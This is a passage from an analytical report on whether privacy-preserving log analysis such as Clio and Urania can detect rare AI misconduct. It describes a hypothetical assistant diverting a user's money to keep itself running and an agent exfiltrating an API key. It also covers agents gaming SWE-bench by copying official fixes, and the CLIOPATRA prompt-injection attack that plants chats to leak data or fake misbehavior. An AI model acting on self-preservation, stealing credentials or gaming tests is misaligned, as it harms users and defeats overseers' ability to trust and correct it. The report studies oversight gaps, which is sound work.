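
which is 27 percent when ε is 1. A company could keep false alarms rare, but only by missing nearly all the real cases. If it tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 runs, the definition limits the chance of a correct alarm about a single case to 2.72 in 1,000.

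The mathematics is sound, but it may not describe a real harm to privacy. Suppose the company announced only that its assistant had once diverted a customer's money to keep itself running. Readers would learn a lot about the assistant but almost nothing about the treasurer. Differential privacy, which protects the user's record, treats this announcement the same as news of her illness, because the definition compares the probabilities of outputs regardless of their subject.

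In their search-log work, once Korolova and colleagues have established that a query is safe to publish, they also publish the top ten links the search engine returned for it. They add no further protection to the links because anyone can type the query and see them. Some of a model's behavior is public in the same sense. If engineers invent a charity and a budget, and the assistant diverts money again, the new transcript contains no customer's data, and anyone with access to the model could produce one like it.

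But the engineers ran that test because of the treasurer's conversation. If they would not have run it otherwise, publishing the result still depends on one person's record, and the formal guarantee fails. Even from the one-sentence announcement, her board could work out whose case it was, because its members know which assistant she uses and may have noticed the missing $240. Korolova and colleagues stress that whoever releases data can't know in advance what else an attacker knows, which is a good reason for a privacy definition that makes no exceptions for facts that look harmless. A company therefore can't report single episodes reliably and also claim differential privacy for those reports. Whether a report would hurt anyone depends on its wording and on who reads it.

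The guarantee also applies only to outputs. Asif and colleagues assume a trusted curator who holds the full database and answers questions about it, and differential privacy does not limit what the curator sees. If a company's reviewers count as part of the curator, they can read the treasurer's transcript without affecting the guarantee for published statistics.

The difficulty returns when they act on what they read. Kearns and colleagues assume that others may observe any action taken on a person a search has found, so they treat the list of those people as the output. By that standard, a call to the treasurer or a report to a regulator is an output that depends on one record. A company could avoid this only by doing nothing outsiders could notice, which would make the discovery much less useful.

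### Exempting chosen records

Another approach keeps the inequality but changes which pairs of databases it applies to. Kearns and colleagues study searches of a social network for people such as terrorists or carriers of an infectious disease. They divide the population into a protected group and a targeted group. The private data are each person's contacts. The inequality, with δ at zero, has to hold only for two networks that have the same targeted people and differ in the contacts of one protected person. Protected people therefore get ordinary differential privacy for their contacts. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the search will reveal someone as a target, and it doesn't protect links between two targets.

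At the start, the searchers know of only one target. They can find out whether anyone else is a target by investigating that person, for example through surveillance or a medical test, but their budget covers a limited number of investigations. They first investigate the known target's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets they find, until they have found the whole connected group. To find a separate group, they score everyone they haven't yet investigated by closeness to the known targets, add random noise to the scores and investigate people in the resulting order. The output lists only targets.

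The noise hides how any one protected person's contacts affected the search order. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) notes that the privacy loss grows with the number of separate groups the searchers find, not with the number of people they investigate. In simulations on two large social networks, the private search found almost as many targets as the same search without noise.

A similar scheme might work for AI transcripts, although Kearns and colleagues did not design theirs for that. The targets would be goal-revealing episodes, an investigation would mean an authorized person reading the full transcript, and closeness would mean similarity to known cases. The limit p(1) ≤ δ would no longer apply to an episode, because databases with and without it would not have to produce similar outputs. Other users would keep their privacy guarantee against anyone who sees only the results.

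The treasurer would lose her privacy entirely. In the terrorism example, the target has arguably forfeited the right to privacy. The treasurer only asked for help with a spreadsheet, so she is more like the infected patient, whose privacy is overridden because other people need to know. Reviewers would also read the conversations of users who turn out to be protected, since the guarantee only keeps those conversations from showing in the output. The search also has to start from a known case, and the first case is often the hardest to find.

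Asif and colleagues address a different problem, in which a record counts as anomalous only by comparison with the others. They use an existing definition: record i in database x is a (β, r)-anomaly if it is present and

B_x(i, r) ≤ β,

where B_x(i, r) is the number of records within distance r of it, counting itself. A fixed list of exempt records would then leak information about ordinary people. Suppose β is 10 and a record has exactly 10 records within range. It is an anomaly, but one more person with similar data would have made it normal. Anyone who sees it on the exempt list learns that this other person is not in the database.

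Their solution, sensitive privacy, protects normal records and those close to normal. A record is k-sensitive if it is normal or could become normal after at most k records are added or removed. If two databases differ by one sensitive record, the probability of any output can differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε. For databases further apart, the factor is e^(εd), where d is the fewest steps needed to turn one into the other, each adding or removing one sensitive record. Ordinary and borderline records get the full guarantee, and protection typically weakens as a record stands out more, so the alarm can be most accurate for the most extreme cases. *DPOAD* (2022) similarly lowers the privacy of anomalies so that outside analysts hired by a company can find them.

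How this would work for an AI assistant depends on what the distance measures. If it measures similarity of topic, the treasurer's request to tidy a spreadsheet is normal, so it would get full protection and not be flagged. A person who describes a very rare illness would lose protection, although the assistant did nothing unusual. Measuring distance on a facet about the model's conduct would avoid both problems, though the user would still lose some privacy because of the assistant's behavior.

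### Who decides which records lose protection

Both definitions leave this choice to others. Kearns and colleagues take the division between protected and targeted people as given, whether it is set by law, policy or choice. If a company classed every conversation as a target, no protected users would remain, and any procedure would satisfy the definition. The protection users get therefore depends on how narrowly the targeted category is defined.

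In sensitive privacy, experts in the field choose β and r, or find them by exploring the data. A larger k protects more people but makes more anomalies hard to detect. Asif and colleagues support exemptions by citing European data protection law, which they read as allowing exceptions to a person's privacy for illegal activity. That might cover a bank's search for fraud, but it doesn't cover the treasurer, who broke no law. A company would need another justification, such as her consent or a duty to investigate its own product.

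The company that would write the criterion also built the model. It may be tempted to draw the category too broadly if it is curious about its customers, or too narrowly if it would rather not find an embarrassing case. A classifier would probably make the first selection, and it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of ten million conversations (invented figures), the users in 10,000 conversations would lose protection over a handful of real episodes. Exempting a conversation only after a person has confirmed the episode would avoid that, but the person would have to read the transcript to confirm it.

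Cryptography can at least divide the power to identify people among several parties. *A Framework of Privacy Preserving Anomaly Detection* describes a system in which no single entity can identify users, yet bad behavior is always traceable. A company using such a system could not identify the treasurer on its own. Someone would still have to define bad behavior, though, and in her case it was the assistant that behaved badly.

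## Experiments on what cluster summaries leak and what they miss

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so the case for trusting it depends on experiments. In most of them, researchers check whether personal details reach the people who read the cluster descriptions. They have done much less to measure what the descriptions leave out.

### Accuracy tests on common subjects

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries by hand against 200 Claude.ai conversations, half chosen at random and half that an automated classifier had marked as possibly harmful. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This tendency helps to catch misuse by customers, but nobody tested whether the model would also tend to keep something strange that the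 assistant did, such as moving the treasurer's $240 in an otherwise dull session. Even when a summary is complete, Clio puts the conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

Clio correctly sorted 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic chats in a test built from 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. To create the chats, Claude proposed narrower subjects within each category, wrote opening messages in 15 languages and then played the assistant's part. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without the list of categories. The researchers then gave it the list and had it assign each cluster to the best match. Random guessing would have been right 5 percent of the time. In a parallel test with 19,488 chats on 18 worrying subjects, such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating, accuracy fell to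 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which probably also made the synthetic chats worse.

Supplying the true categories makes the task easier. When Clio generated its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The researchers found the groupings sensible overall but gave no accuracy figure.

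A high score on the test doesn't show that Clio catches rare conduct, because a chat counts as correct if its cluster ends up in the right broad category. If the treasurer's conversation had been in the test set, filing it under financial planning would have counted as correct, even if the summary omitted the transfer. Clio could miss every odd act in the data and still score 100 percent. Anthropic ran another check for *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, comparing results from whole clusters with results from single conversations. The two agreed well on questions such as how much different occupations use AI, but those questions also concern broad categories.

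The Clio paper's accuracy figures apply only to topics, and Anthropic warns in its 2026 appendix against citing them to support clusters about the model's behavior. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a reason to expect mistakes about behavior. Some agents taking the coding test SWE-bench had looked up the official fix in a project's history instead of working it out. The researchers showed one of these lookups to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. Newer models may do better, but a model asked a general question about misconduct could easily overlook a kind that nobody has described to it.

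### Tests for leaked personal details

Tamkin and colleagues ran their privacy test on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. An auditing model scored the raw conversations, their summaries and the cluster descriptions on the 1-to-5 scale of Clio's final audit, where lower means less private. About 10 percent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as unacceptable, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries. None of the cluster descriptions scored 3 or below.

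This test doesn't show how much the minimum cluster size contributes to preventing leaks, because Clio also newly instructs the naming model to omit private details before the last stage. The final count of zero leaks is also based on few cases. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, there were only about 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a leak rate of up to 6 percent.

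The result also depends on the accuracy of the auditing model. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples and found it 98 percent accurate. They made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into real descriptions. A model that reliably detects names may still miss a combination of ordinary facts that points to one person.

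*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured a cruder kind of leak, in which text from a conversation appears word for word in a published description. Mehta generated 3,000 short synthetic conversations and planted canaries in 60 percent of them. A canary is a unique invented string, such as a fake email address, so finding one in a description proves a leak. Canaries ended up in 52 of the 54 clusters, and 50 of those 52 leaked when the descriptions quoted example conversations. There were no leaks after Mehta added a minimum cluster size of 25 and a filter that deleted email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and anything else resembling a canary.

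Mehta did not test the minimum and the filter separately, but the published numbers suggest that the filter accounted for nearly all of the reduction in leaks. The minimum reduced the number of clusters from 54 to 32, and all 32 contained canaries. Only two canary clusters had not leaked in the first run, so if both runs formed the same clusters, at least 30 of the 32 had leaked and would have leaked again with the minimum alone. The filter's task was easy because it searched for the same patterns that Mehta had planted.

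The drawback of the minimum is clearer. It removed 22 clusters, or 41 percent of the total, but these held only 136 of the 1,835 canaries. If the canaries were evenly spread, the removed clusters contained about 7 percent of the conversations, or about ten each. An analyst would still see most of the traffic but would lose two fifths of the distinct groups. Mehta's measure of quality, the similarity of conversations within a cluster, rose slightly from 0.653 to 0.662, but it doesn't account for the groups that were removed.

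### An attack that exploits the minimum

Clio writes its descriptions from summaries and doesn't quote conversations, so an attacker has to get a private detail past several models. Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack called CLIOPATRA to do this, and will present it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They used 1,000 public WildChat conversations and 100 synthetic medical conversations, and the medical conversations were the targets. Clusters averaged 50 chats. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn the diagnosis.

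The attacker plants one fewer chat than the minimum cluster size, each resembling the target's conversation. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster is just large enough to appear. Otherwise, Clio drops it. The planted chats also contain instructions to the models in the pipeline (prompt injection), which lead the naming model to include the diagnosis. The attack exploits the fact that a single conversation can determine whether a cluster appears, which is also why a fixed minimum is incompatible with differential privacy.

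Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio with four families of models. An informed guess from the known facts alone was right for 22 percent of the targets. An attacker who also had the cluster descriptions could search them for disease names or have an AI model interpret them, and guessed if nothing turned up. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a matching cluster appeared.

| Models running Clio | Right answers, text search | Right answers, AI model | Targets answered, cautious version | Precision of those answers |
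|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for, leaked least. Annamalai and colleagues' headline result of 65 percent matches the figure for Qwen, compared with 17 percent for Claude. However, an attacker who does get an answer can trust it, so even a low success rate is serious for the people affected.

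The attack depends on details surviving the first privacy layer. Claude Haiku 3, the small model that wrote the summaries, kept the diagnosis in 49 of 100 summaries. Clio's instructions list names, places and contact details but not illnesses, so the model arguably followed them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's developers claim to protect far more than names. The result is mildly encouraging for the study of rare conduct, because a telling detail from a single conversation survived about half the time, at least when it was part of what the user asked about.

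Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a diagnosis. In the final audit, the auditing models rated none of them unacceptable and gave more than half the top mark, often because they contained no names or places. The 98 percent accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured evidently does not hold for descriptions like these.

Larger datasets make the attack much harder. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious version answered for 26 percent of targets when the dataset held 1,000 chats, 8 percent at 10,000 and 2 percent at 100,000. The 2 percent was only two people, but both answers were correct.

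Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring remedies, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations "extremely difficult in practice". The company publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, cluster tightly and get past human reviewers.

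Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, and people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and have a motive to attack it. Anthropic's audit did not consider attackers with both that knowledge and a motive. Annamalai and colleagues add that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations, which malicious actors reportedly do routinely.

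Anthropic seems right that the attack would be hard to carry out. The experiments always included the target's conversation in the dataset, but a study that samples 1 conversation in 40 would usually miss it. The attacker would also need to plant about 2,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and couldn't control exactly how many were sampled. Human review is less reassuring, because Annamalai and colleagues also built a disguised version of the attack, in which the description appears to be about something harmless. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it produced answers almost as often as the open version (for 25 percent of targets, compared with 26), and only about 15 percent of the descriptions mentioned the person's age, gender or symptoms. The critics are therefore right that Clio's protection depends on how hard an attack is to carry out.

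Planted chats could also mislead people who study the model. Someone who wanted to make it look like Claude steals access keys could stage chats from enough accounts to meet the minimum cluster size, and readers without transcripts couldn't tell them from real behavior. Anthropic classes this as a threat to research integrity rather than privacy. One advantage of a high minimum is that faking a cluster takes more accounts.

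### What Urania loses in exchange for a guarantee

Liu and colleagues built Urania to provide the differential privacy that Clio lacks. Urania adds noise to the cluster centers, cluster sizes and keyword counts. Each conversation contributes at most five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. A model then writes each cluster's description from its most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary.

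To measure what this costs, they ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then calculated how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
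| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high setting. Even the high setting is lenient, with a total ε of about 5 for the cluster sizes and keyword list combined. The earlier calculations of how likely a small cluster is to appear used an ε of 1.

Topics disappeared faster than clusters at first, with 36 percent of topics and 11 percent of clusters lost between very low and low privacy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they can't tell which. If it excludes the unusual ones, which seems likely, an investigator would lose the most interesting material first.

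The descriptions that remain are often vague. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on its keyword list. Similarly, a description cannot clearly mention an assistant serving its own interests unless the list contains a word for that. AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues think human readers might be more sensitive to the missing detail.

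Urania resists CLIOPATRA better than Clio does. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's precision was 100 percent against Clio, 65 percent against Urania with an ε of 50, and 48 percent against Urania with an ε of 25. Annamalai and colleagues chose these very weak privacy settings for comparison and say the settings would probably be inadequate in practice.

Systems that add noise still need a cutoff. The system in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) adds noise to each cluster's size and publishes nothing about clusters whose noisy size is below 50. The tests used 2,000 records, so a group had to make up about 2.5 percent of the data to have an even chance of appearing.

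### The Imperial College test and the plan for higher minimums

The testers from Imperial College's AI Security and Privacy Lab worked on real clusters from Anthropic's 2026 pilot. Anthropic also gave them a document defining privacy violations, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks. They identified no user and found no violation as Anthropic defined it. Their result is good evidence about the risk from someone who only reads the published data. It does not address CLIOPATRA, because the sampling period was over and the testers could not plant anything. They also saw the clusters only after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every one and redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of them in each study.

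The testers could link one cluster to an open-source project with high confidence because its description contained distinctive phrases. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people may use the same tool and the testers could not connect its use to any identifiable person, small group or organization. The company removed no clusters as a result. Besides raising the minimum group size, it still plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrasing and to apply the testers' method to future releases before publishing them.

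Anthropic calls the higher minimum the most effective of these measures. A higher minimum would hide tools with few users, but a popular project might still meet it. Changing how the model writes descriptions addresses the cause more directly and would not hide any rare behavior.

The other experiments offer little support for a much higher minimum. Some minimum is clearly necessary, because a description of three people's conversations may in effect describe one of them. But in CanaryBench, the filter seems to have stopped the leaks. Against CLIOPATRA, raising the minimum from 50 to 250 would force the attacker to get 249 planted chats into the sample instead of 49. In a study of 250,000 conversations, the same change would mean that a behavior had to occur in 1 in 1,000 conversations, rather than 1 in 5,000, to have an even chance of appearing. Both requirements grow about fivefold, but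 a determined attacker can meet the higher one by opening more accounts, while researchers can't make a rare behavior more common. No published experiment seems to have measured leaks at different minimums, which a company would need to choose one sensibly. Mehta suggests trying values from 10 to 100.

Companies nevertheless have a strong incentive to keep raising the minimum group size. An outsider can demonstrate a leak by publishing it, which forces the company to respond, but showing that a study missed something requires access to the conversations, which few people have. Unless companies test for omissions themselves, most published evidence will support higher minimums, regardless of whether leaks or omissions do more harm.

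Larger samples make rare behaviors more visible, but they don't clearly solve the privacy problem. Although CLIOPATRA succeeds less often on larger samples, a sample ten times as large is also ten times as likely to include any given person, so that person's overall risk could still rise.

### The missing experiment with planted episodes

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test for omissions, which is to plant a known number of strange episodes in a large log, run the pipeline and count how many reach a reader.

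Liu and colleagues came closest, although they were testing privacy. They ran Urania and a simplified Clio on sets of 100 synthetic chats, including the same health conversation in half of 200 runs. A simple detector compared the cluster summaries with that conversation to judge whether it had been present. With the simplified Clio, the detector scored a run with the conversation higher than a run without it 58 percent of the time. With Urania, it did so 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

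These low scores suggest that the summaries reveal little about the health conversation, which protects the user but would hinder an investigator looking for a rare case. The simplified Clio has no minimum cluster size, yet a conversation that made up 1 percent of the data left hardly any trace. This fits the idea that single cases disappear into larger clusters before any minimum applies. The evidence is weak, because some of the other chats were also about health and a better detector might have found more. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically shifts such a figure by about 4 percentage points, so the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

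Zhong and colleagues' work gives some idea of what an investigator can find without privacy limits. Their tool, Hodoscope, divides agent runs into single actions, summarizes each one and highlights actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, such as runs by different models on the same test. A person then reads the highlighted actions. In runs by one coding model on SWE-bench, 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2 percent, involved looking through the project's history. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order found a confirmed case of cheating after about 3 actions, compared with 29 in random order. The tool also revealed a previously unknown flaw in another coding test, Commit0, that let agents copy the original code from the project's history. After the organizers fixed it, one model's score dropped from 50 to 18.8 percent.

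Hodoscope's summaries leave out details of the specific project, much as Clio's leave out names, and this made the SWE-bench exploit easier to find. When Zhong and colleagues skipped the summaries, the reviewer had to look at about 31 actions to find it instead of 3. Removing identifying detail therefore need not hinder a search for odd behavior, as long as the summaries describe what the agent did. Comparing groups could also help Anthropic, because the pilot's Claude Code sample covered periods before and after a model release.

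Hodoscope works best for behavior that is fairly common in one group. Zhong and colleagues deliberately do not look for actions that are rare everywhere, and one action in 50 is far more frequent than the episodes at issue here. They measured how soon a reviewer finds the first case but did not measure how many cases the tool misses. Their reviewers also confirmed each finding by reading the original action, which reviewers cannot do in aggregated analysis.

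Researchers could plant 1, 10, 50 and 200 synthetic episodes in which an assistant serves its own interests, vary the facet and the minimum group size, and record the stage at which each episode disappears. They could use WildChat, a public dataset into which Annamalai and colleagues have already mixed synthetic conversations, so no customer's privacy would be at stake. At the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues give, a Clio run on 250,000 short chats would cost only about $120. Synthetic episodes would probably resemble one another more than real ones do, so the test would tend to overstate how many real episodes a company could find. If the pipeline lost 50 episodes that were nearly alike, it would therefore almost certainly lose 50 real ones.

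## What aggregated studies of deployed assistants have found

Anthropic has published aggregated studies covering more than three million real conversations and agent actions. The rarest model behavior with a reported rate occurred in about 1 in 10,000 conversations. None of the studies describes a one-off episode, and their filters and sampling would probably have excluded the treasurer's case before any minimum cluster size applied.

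Three of the studies look closely at what Claude did as well as what users wanted. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) catalogs the values that Claude expressed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers tool calls, the single actions an agent takes with software, such as running a command or sending an email.

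| Study | Sample | Removed before the analysis | Rarest conduct with a published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 700,000 Claude.ai conversations, February 2025 | The 56% that were mostly factual | Values such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly about 1 in 10,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 | Purely technical conversations | Severe potential to distort a user's actions, 1 in 6,000 |
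| Anthropic, on agents | 998,481 tool calls by API customers' agents | No filter by subject reported | Irreversible actions, 1 in 125 |

### Values at odds with Claude's training

Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence Claude's answer to a subjective question. A Claude model read each conversation and listed the values the assistant had shown, in one to four words each, such as "patient wellbeing". This produced 3,307 distinct values. A few were very common, and "helpfulness" appeared in 23 percent of conversations, but three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 percent, or fewer than about 123 of the 308,210 conversations that remained after filtering.

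Anthropic had tried to train some of the rare values out of Claude. These included "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", and most occurred about 0.01 percent of the time, or in about 31 conversations each. That is fewer than the minimum of 50 used as an example earlier. Huang and colleagues give no exact minimum, but it was evidently low, because they describe removing features that "only one or a few conversations have".

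The short labels probably helped too, because a label such as "self-preservation" could group self-serving acts that full-sentence summaries would scatter over several clusters. This is the most encouraging published result for studying a model's aims this way.

In *Values in the wild*, a blog post about the study, Anthropic says Claude most likely expressed such values because of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules. Saffron Huang, the lead author, told the news site VentureBeat the same and stressed that the cases were very rare. The data give this explanation some support, since the undesirable values were concentrated in particular tasks, and users who expressed a value such as "deception" were overwhelmingly trying to get around Claude's guardrails.

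Fiction could also explain some of the cases. When Huang and colleagues checked the labels by hand, they had trouble separating Claude's values from the content it wrote on request. If a user asks for a prayer, for example, the label may be "religious devotion". A villain's speech could likewise receive the label "dominance" without any jailbreak.

Both explanations are plausible for most of the 31 or so conversations behind a typical rare value, but the researchers could not read them. If 30 were jailbreaks and Claude had acted on an aim of its own in the other one, the published label and rate would be the same. The privacy rules also made the jailbreak explanation harder to test, because by default the researchers could compare only two attributes at a time. They could see which tasks went with "dominance", or which user values did, but not all three together. To study one such combination,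 they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations and analyze each type of response separately. They passed the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams for further investigation.

It is also unclear how reliable the rare labels are. Human reviewers agreed with the labels for Claude's values in 98.8 percent of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations. A value that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly be absent from a sample that small. If the labeling model wrongly wrote "amorality" once in every 10,000 conversations, its mistakes could account for the entire reported rate. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a Claude model judging Claude may be predisposed to see helpful behavior. Such a model might well have labeled the treasurer's session "thoroughness".

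The treasurer's session would probably not have reached that stage anyway, because the filter kept only conversations in which the assistant had to make subjective judgments, and its instructions list "Create a financial report" as an example of a mostly objective task. Huang and colleagues assumed that value judgments were highly unlikely to appear in objective tasks. That assumption is reasonable for a study of the advice Claude gives, but a model with a hidden aim could pursue that aim just as easily while working on a spreadsheet.

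The follow-up study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, is easier to interpret but less sensitive to rare conduct. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, and compressed the results into four axes, such as warmth versus rigor, which capture 15 percent of the variation. In the main differences they report, models sit 0.08 to 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average. If a new model did something bizarre in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and each of those conversations lay ten standard deviations from the average, the model's position would move by only 0.001 standard deviations. Anthropic suggests using the axes to flag unexpected shifts before and after a release. That should work for a broad change in character, such as a model becoming more deferential, but a rare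 behavior would not show up.

### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgment

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. The researchers could rarely observe this directly, so they measured the potential for it. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. For example, the potential for "reality distortion" is severe if a user thinks common symptoms point to a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats.

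According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as when Claude writes a message to a partner and the user sends it word for word. In a sample of 1.5 million, those rates correspond to about 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations. The study counted them using a fixed scale, without clustering.

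Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If Claude wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, mistakes would make up about 65 percent of the reported cases of severe reality distortion. Anthropic checked the ratings against human labels, which makes a large error less likely. On a related scale for users who treat Claude as an authority, even calling it "Master", moderate cases were rarer (about 1 in 8,500) than severe ones (1 in 3,900), although severe cases were the rarest on every other scale. The reversal may be real, or the rating model may have had trouble applying the moderate grade.

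The study also describes clusters of conversations in which users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The descriptions refer to "about 50 instances", which is probably not the size of the cluster. The model that names Clio's clusters reads 50 summaries from each, so the number may only be how many it read. A cluster of 50 would also be only 1 in 30,000 conversations, and such cases seem to have been more common than that, at about 0.57 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

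Anthropic concludes that these patterns arise because users hand over their judgment and Claude goes along, without pushing them in any direction. The clusters are reasonable evidence that this is the usual cause, but they can't show that it is the only one. If Claude had steered a few users for reasons of its own, their conversations could have received the same severe rating as the rest and gone unnoticed among the 1,150. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not have noticed Claude influencing one person gradually over several conversations that each looked harmless.

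The filter removed purely technical conversations, such as coding help, because the risk of disempowerment there is very low. That was sensible for this study, but the filter would also have removed the conversation in which the coding agent copied an access key.

To study trends over a year, the researchers used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down shares the full conversation, so this feedback is one source of whole transcripts. As a way to find misconduct, though, it depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and the treasurer who never noticed the missing $240 might have clicked thumbs up. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments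 or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

### Agent actions studied one at a time

In the agent study, Claude scored nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and published the average scores of some clusters. One of the riskiest, "Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features", averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. An API key is a password that programs use, and exfiltrating it means smuggling it out, so this cluster resembles the invented case of the copied access key.

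A reader can't tell from the label who wanted the key stolen. A customer may have asked for a backdoor, a tester may have staged the situation to see whether the agent would build one, or the agent may have acted without being asked. The high autonomy score doesn't show which of these happened, because an agent given a single order to carry out a whole attack also works independently. Anthropic believes that many of these calls were evaluations, but it could not inspect the data or separate tests from real use.

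Anthropic's explanation is probably right, partly because the study excluded clusters with too few calls or too few customers. Security testers repeat the same scenario many times, and several companies may use the same test, so staged thefts can easily meet both minimums. A real theft by an agent would be much less likely to meet them. The minimum cluster size is therefore more likely to exclude real misconduct than staged misconduct, and an analyst who gets used to dismissing such clusters as tests could dismiss a real one too.

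Anthropic says in a footnote that, because of the minimum group size, tasks that only a few customers perform "will not surface in this analysis". Irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of calls, or about 8,000, and included ordinary ones such as emailing a customer. The post does not give the sizes of the riskiest clusters.

Sampling single calls also makes a rare act hard to find. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in a session and copies a key in one of them, and the study samples 1 call in 1,000. The sample has an 18 percent chance of including at least one call from the session but only a 0.1 percent chance of including the call that copied the key. Claude sees the conversation history before each sampled call, so a later call might reveal the theft, but only if a question covered earlier conduct. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so it couldn't follow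 what happened after a sampled call.

Anthropic can study whole sessions of its own product, Claude Code. It had Claude classify 500,000 occasions on which a user interrupted the agent. Interruptions are a promising place to look for misconduct because a user was watching and decided to step in. The most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive" (17 percent). The five published reasons account for only 68 percent of interruptions. Anthropic doesn't list the reasons for the other 160,000 or so, and some of those users may have stopped an agent that was doing something they had not asked for.

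Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that many of them were still paying attention.

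### What outside researchers learned in the 2026 pilot

Anthropic designed all of these studies, but its 2026 pilot let three outside groups ask their own questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

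The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its usage policies. It had more control over the earlier stages. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, its legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions, and its staff ran the analyses and had the final say on which results to share. The groups then had about 60 days to analyze the results they received.

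METR's sample was the most relevant to goal-revealing episodes because it consisted of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, but METR used it to estimate how much time the agent saves. METR had not finished its analysis when Anthropic announced the pilot. Its early results suggest that newer models speed up work more than older ones, and that Claude's estimates of how long a task would take without AI correlate with times measured in an earlier study of developers. The early results include nothing about agents exceeding their instructions, but this isn't evidence that the agents behaved well, because the study was about productivity.

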